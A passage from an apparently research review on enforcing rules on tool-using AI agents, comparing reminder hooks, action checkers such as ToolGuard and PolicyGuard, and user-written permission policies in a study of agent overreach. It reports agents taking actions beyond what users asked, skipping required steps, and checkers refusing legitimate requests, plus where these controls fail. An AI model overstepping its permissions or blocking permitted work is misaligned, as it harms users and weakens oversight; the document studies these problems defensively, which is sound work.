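4. A limit on the number of reminders prevents an endless loop.

They tried this hook on seven tasks, with three attempts at each. Success rose from 7 of 21 attempts to 19 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 11 of 21 to 19 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These gains are large, but three attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. When each task is counted once, Sol improved on five and Luna on four, and neither got worse on any. If the hook made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all five changes going in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.063, and for four changes it would be 0.125. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The hook was also designed for this type of failure,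 so the test does not show how much hooks help in general.

A further experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra to test whether the content of the reminder matters. It covered 14 tasks, with two attempts at each, and used reminders for several kinds of failure:

| Version | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 11 of 28 |
| Specific reminder | 17 of 28 |
| General advice at the same moment | 10 of 28 |
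| Instruction to verify the work before finishing | 11 of 28 |
| Instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 of 28 |

Only the specific reminder clearly helped. It beat general advice given at the same moment by 25 points, but the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 7.1 to 46.4, p = 0.061). Neither interrupting the agent nor telling it to check its work was enough, so a useful reminder probably has to name the rule or the step.

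With hooks, the share of 87 tasks that the agent solved in both of two attempts rose for all three models. Sol's share rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, but its hooks intervened on 81 tasks and raised the total cost by 47.7%. Terra's more selective hooks intervened on 15 tasks and increased its share from 55.2% to 60.9%, while raising the cost by 0.9%.

These reminders concerned steps needed to finish a task, not rules set by a user. Agarwal and Jain also co-founded the company that makes the hook software. A similar hook could plausibly help agents follow standing rules, but Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment showed that a reminder does not guarantee compliance.

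### Checking an action before it takes effect

Checking each tool call can stop a violation even when the agent ignores the rule. Kang and colleagues compared two systems that do this on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Both intercept only actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking.

ToolGuard turns a company's policy into ordinary code. The code examines the details of the agent's proposed action and can look up records, but it cannot read the conversation. If the action fails a check, the agent receives a fixed error message.

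Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard uses a second model to decide whether to allow an action. It reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, then marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the action, it reports what is missing to the agent, such as the customer's confirmation. In the email example, PolicyGuard could check whether the user approved a particular draft, while ToolGuard could check only the recipient and the other details of the call.

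The table shows the results for three agents. The last two columns count tasks that the agent completed in all four runs:

| Agent and check | pass^1 | pass^4 | Refusals, of 24 | Changes, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 64.0% | 46.0% | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, ToolGuard | 57.5% | 52.0% | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 58.0% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 81.5% | 72.0% | 23 | 13 |
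| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard | 58.5% | 58.0% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuard | 84.5% | 78.0% | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 70.0% | 48.0% | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ToolGuard | 51.0% | 44.0% | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard | 69.5% | 60.0% | 24 | 6 |

ToolGuard improved refusals but blocked many legitimate requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of changes completed in every run fell from 13 to 5. With GPT-5.4, ToolGuard lowered the success rate on a single run (pass^1) but raised the rate of succeeding on the same task in four runs out of four (pass^4), because its code gives consistent verdicts.

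PolicyGuard raised pass^4 for all three agents, mainly because they refused every improper request in all four runs. It made little difference on tasks that required a change. An independent check seems to work better than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own actions with the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 was 50.0%, compared with 58.0% with PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuard makes mistakes too. It rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the reply was not simply "yes". In another case, it accepted the agent's incorrect claim that a gift card covered a payment, and only the booking system caught the error. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 still skipped a required look-up before 29.1% of its changes, compared with 33.8% without it.

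The airline results carried over only weakly to retail and telecoms. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard raised the number of tasks solved in all four runs by one in each domain, out of 114 tasks per domain. Of the 88 telecoms tasks that Kang and colleagues classed as requests to refuse, the agent solved 9 in all four runs with PolicyGuard, compared with 8 without it.

The check also added an average of 13 seconds to an airline task for GPT-5.4, 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It raised the cost of running the tests by 21% for GPT-5.4 and about 7% for the others. A company could reasonably accept the added time and cost for refunds and cancellations, but it should first count how many legitimate requests the check blocks.

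### Permissions that users write themselves

Personal agents often have no company policy to enforce, so the user has to set the limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this. In August 2026, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

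One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user, which included all seven that went too far. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Measure | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
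|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, with any set-up | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. Their rules seldom allowed these actions automatically, because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which required the user's approval. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

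It is unclear why this group approved so much more. Cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, but "never" rules blocked only 31 of the 245 excessive actions. Even if users had been asked about those 31 and denied them all, the approval rate would still be 58%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

The comparison has other limits. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment was not fully random. No one's real money or messages were at stake. The definition of an excessive action is also debatable, since it includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved, and a user who knowingly agrees to a useful extra has not lost control of the agent.

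Still, Yan's study suggests that asking the user won't always prevent overstepping. Its participants approved at least 40% of the excessive actions they were asked about, whereas the simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every unauthorised proposal. "Never" rules offer firmer protection if the software recognises which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

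### Failures that these remedies do not reach

None of these remedies reliably enforces a limit that nobody has stated. If a user only asks which emails could be deleted, there may be no written rule against deleting them for a hook to repeat or a checker to apply. A general rule to ask before deleting would cover this case, but users cannot foresee every way an agent might misread a request.

Checks on tool calls also miss what happens outside those calls. PolicyGuard would not stop an agent from promising a refund in conversation, and it cannot catch a required action that the agent omits, such as notifying a manager after a refusal. A hook at the end of the task could catch the missing step, but only if a developer had anticipated the omission.

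Temporary exceptions remain an open problem for agents that use tools. A simple hook would repeat the approval rule even for the one reminder the user wanted sent immediately. A checker that reads the conversation might recognise the exception, but it might also wrongly apply it to the next email. None of the tests of hooks or checkers included a user who suspended a rule for one action and expected it to apply again afterwards.
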